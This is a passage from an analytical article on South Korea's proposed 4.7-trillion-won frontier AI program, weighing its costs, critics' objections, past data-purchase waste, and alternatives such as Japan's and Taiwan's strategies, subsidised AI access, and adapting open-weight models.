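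Keeping both programs for 2027 would not cost much. An put the government's GPU rental for the three remaining teams at 120 billion won for six months, or 40 billion per team. At that rate, supporting two finalists throughout 2027 would cost

40 billion × 2 teams × 2 half-years = 160 billion won,

about 3.4% of the frontier program. Han Jun-ho, who warned against double spending, still wants the ministry to reuse the older project's technology and people. Choi Kyoung-jin likewise wants it to avoid buying the same data twice and to consider upgrading existing models. Neither request requires closing the older project.

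An unnamed industry official told Nam that the government should link the two programs because companies had already committed substantial resources to the first. This explains why those companies want continuity, but their past spending doesn't show that they are the right choice for the new program. 헤럴드경제 미주판's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026) put the amount already invested in the older project at 200 billion won. That public spending doesn't show they are the right choice either, because the government can't recover it by continuing.

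### Money or strategy

Han Dong-hoon was criticizing the government's review of the older project when he complained that Korea had lacked a strategy, and we can't infer from that complaint how he would spend 4.7 trillion won.

An made the complaint more specific. He welcomed Ryu's admission in August that the existing contest could not produce a top model, but feared that the government would repeat its old mistakes with more money. He had a recent example in the ministry's purchases of AI training data, on which the Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, published its findings on 12 August.

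The ministry spent 1.63 trillion won on 908 datasets between 2017 and 2024. The auditors found that agencies had built similar datasets without coordinating and had checked their quality in different ways. Some errors stayed in the data because the suppliers had gone out of business. Companies still complained that they couldn't find data worth using.

This is a warning about data, the frontier program's second-largest expense. The program has 800 billion won for data in 2027, about half of what the ministry spent in those eight years. If it buys data the same way, it will waste a lot of money faster than before. The developer should at least train small models on samples of the data before the ministry pays for the rest.

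An's other main example is the National AI Computing Center, a data center that the state planned to build with private partners. Two calls for bids in 2025 attracted no bidders. The terms gave the public side 51% of the shares and required the private partners to buy those shares back on demand. They also required up to half of the center's AI chips to be Korean-designed by 2030. The government then reduced the public stake to less than 30% and dropped the other two conditions. A consortium led by Samsung SDS was the only bidder, and the government confirmed it as the operator in May 2026.

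An blames the chip requirement for the delay and considers the episode about as clean an experiment as policy can offer. But the government changed the terms on chips, state control and the buyback all at once, so companies may have objected more to one of the other two. An objection to state control would matter here because a won-for-won match would leave the state with half of the frontier developer, almost the same share as in the failed calls.

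The opposition doubts that the ministry did enough planning. Park said a budget of more than 4 trillion won rested on three pages of material, according to 송 (2026), in *박정하 "李정부 프론티어 AI 사업, 3쪽 자료로 예산 4조…AI 대장동 의문"*. He also wondered whether the project was an "AI Daejang-dong", a reference to a property scandal from President Lee's time as mayor of Seongnam. With that comparison he insinuated corruption, which is a different charge from poor planning.

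The ministry's public statements partly support his criticism of the planning. It called the figures of 5 trillion won and 10,000 GPUs premature almost five weeks after sending its draft budget to the finance authorities, and then asked for nearly those amounts. The May draft may have contained different figures, and the talks may really have been unsettled. Publishing the draft would clear this up.

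Choi Hyung-du believes that using GPUs well matters more than acquiring them, as 박 (2026) reported in *최형두 의원 "GPU 확보보다 활용 중요...예산·인프라 계획 점검*. The arithmetic supports this view, because raising utilisation from 20% to 40% adds as much usable computing power as buying a second cluster and running it at 20%, without spending another 3.85 trillion won.

The critics have shown that the government could waste a larger budget, but they haven't shown that the old one was big enough. A team with 1,000 GPUs can't do the experiments that a Chinese lab does with tens of thousands, however good its strategy.

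### What else the money could buy

Japan and Taiwan have chosen to spend on other things, and An prefers their approach. Japan had more than 30 domestic language models by March 2026, but in An's account none of their developers had joined the competition to build frontier models. Japan's Digital Agency instead built a generative AI platform called Gennai, selected seven suppliers and gave about 180,000 civil servants access. The first three rounds of GENIAC, Japan's support program for domestic models, totaled 33.9 billion yen, or about 300 billion won, compared with a budget of 530 billion won through 2027 for the older Korean project.

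In 2026 Japan's GENIAC shifted toward models for robots and data from factories, areas where the country is already strong. Japan is still pursuing large computing projects, including a physical AI project that is set to use nearly three times as many Rubin GPUs as Korea's frontier program.

Taiwan officially redefined its national language model as infrastructure to help industry use AI, with no aim of competing at the frontier. Taiwanese hardware companies also put NT$300 million, about 9.3 billion won, into a foundation that pays engineers to work on widely used open-source software for running AI models. An thinks this could give Taiwan influence over technical standards for very little money.

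He objects more fundamentally to public money that spares companies from having to satisfy customers. He argues that a startup with no sales has to improve its product, unless it can rely on government programs and prepare its next application instead. He applies this to Korea's planned free chatbot, whose operators must use approved Korean models for at least half of the service. Guaranteed demand would weaken Upstage's reason to compete on price.

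As an alternative, he points to FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer due to supply at least 8,800 AI chips to a data center in Stockholm. He estimates the deal at about 123 billion won, close to the cost of the six months of GPU rental for the three contest teams. Foreign sales are a better sign of quality than government support. But FuriosaAI already has a product to sell, whereas a frontier AI developer has to spend billions of dollars first. That is a reason for the state to share the risk, provided it is willing to stop if the model fails.

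Lee Seung-hyun sees a different purpose for the money: keeping more of Korea's future AI spending in the country. Korea exported $192.4 billion of semiconductors in the first half of 2026, but ran a $6.44 billion deficit in knowledge services, the largest since the second half of 2010. The deficit in software licenses, which include payments for AI, was a record. Lee expects payments abroad to rise as AI agents take over work and money that now goes to salaries goes to foreign developers instead.

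The trade argument is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The Bank of Korea says AI payments are still small but growing very fast, and Korea doesn't measure them separately. Lee Seung-hyun also says the model accounts for 70% of each token's value, and chips, electricity and data centers for the other 30%, but he gives no source for the split. A company that runs a free Chinese model in a Korean data center doesn't pay a foreign developer for each token, so the trade argument supports adapting open models as much as building a new one.

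Spending the money on access would help more people sooner. About 23.45 million Koreans used ChatGPT in April. At $20 a month, $3.46 billion would buy each of them a subscription for

$3.46 billion ÷ 23.45 million ÷ $20 = 7.4 months.

The state would own nothing after subsidizing AI use, though some people would have learned to use AI well. A smaller program for schools, public services or small businesses could be better value than subsidizing people who already use AI.

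Adapting an open-weight model would come much closer to Ryu's performance goal. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores about 40 points higher on the Intelligence Index than the best model from the remaining contest teams. Korea could start from its weights, add Korean data and train it on long tasks. Even if that took the whole planned cluster for a month, it would use up about $59 million of the chips' value, less than 2% of the program's budget. Staff, data and security testing would add to the cost, but the total should be far below $3.5 billion.

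Adapting a Chinese model would leave Korea dependent on a Chinese developer for the next base model, and Korea would learn less about building one itself. Adaptation is still probably the better choice for anyone who mainly wants better AI in Korean hospitals and offices next year. The reason to pay much more is the fear that the United States will cut off access again and that China will stop publishing its models, and neither Bae nor his critics can reliably estimate how likely that is.
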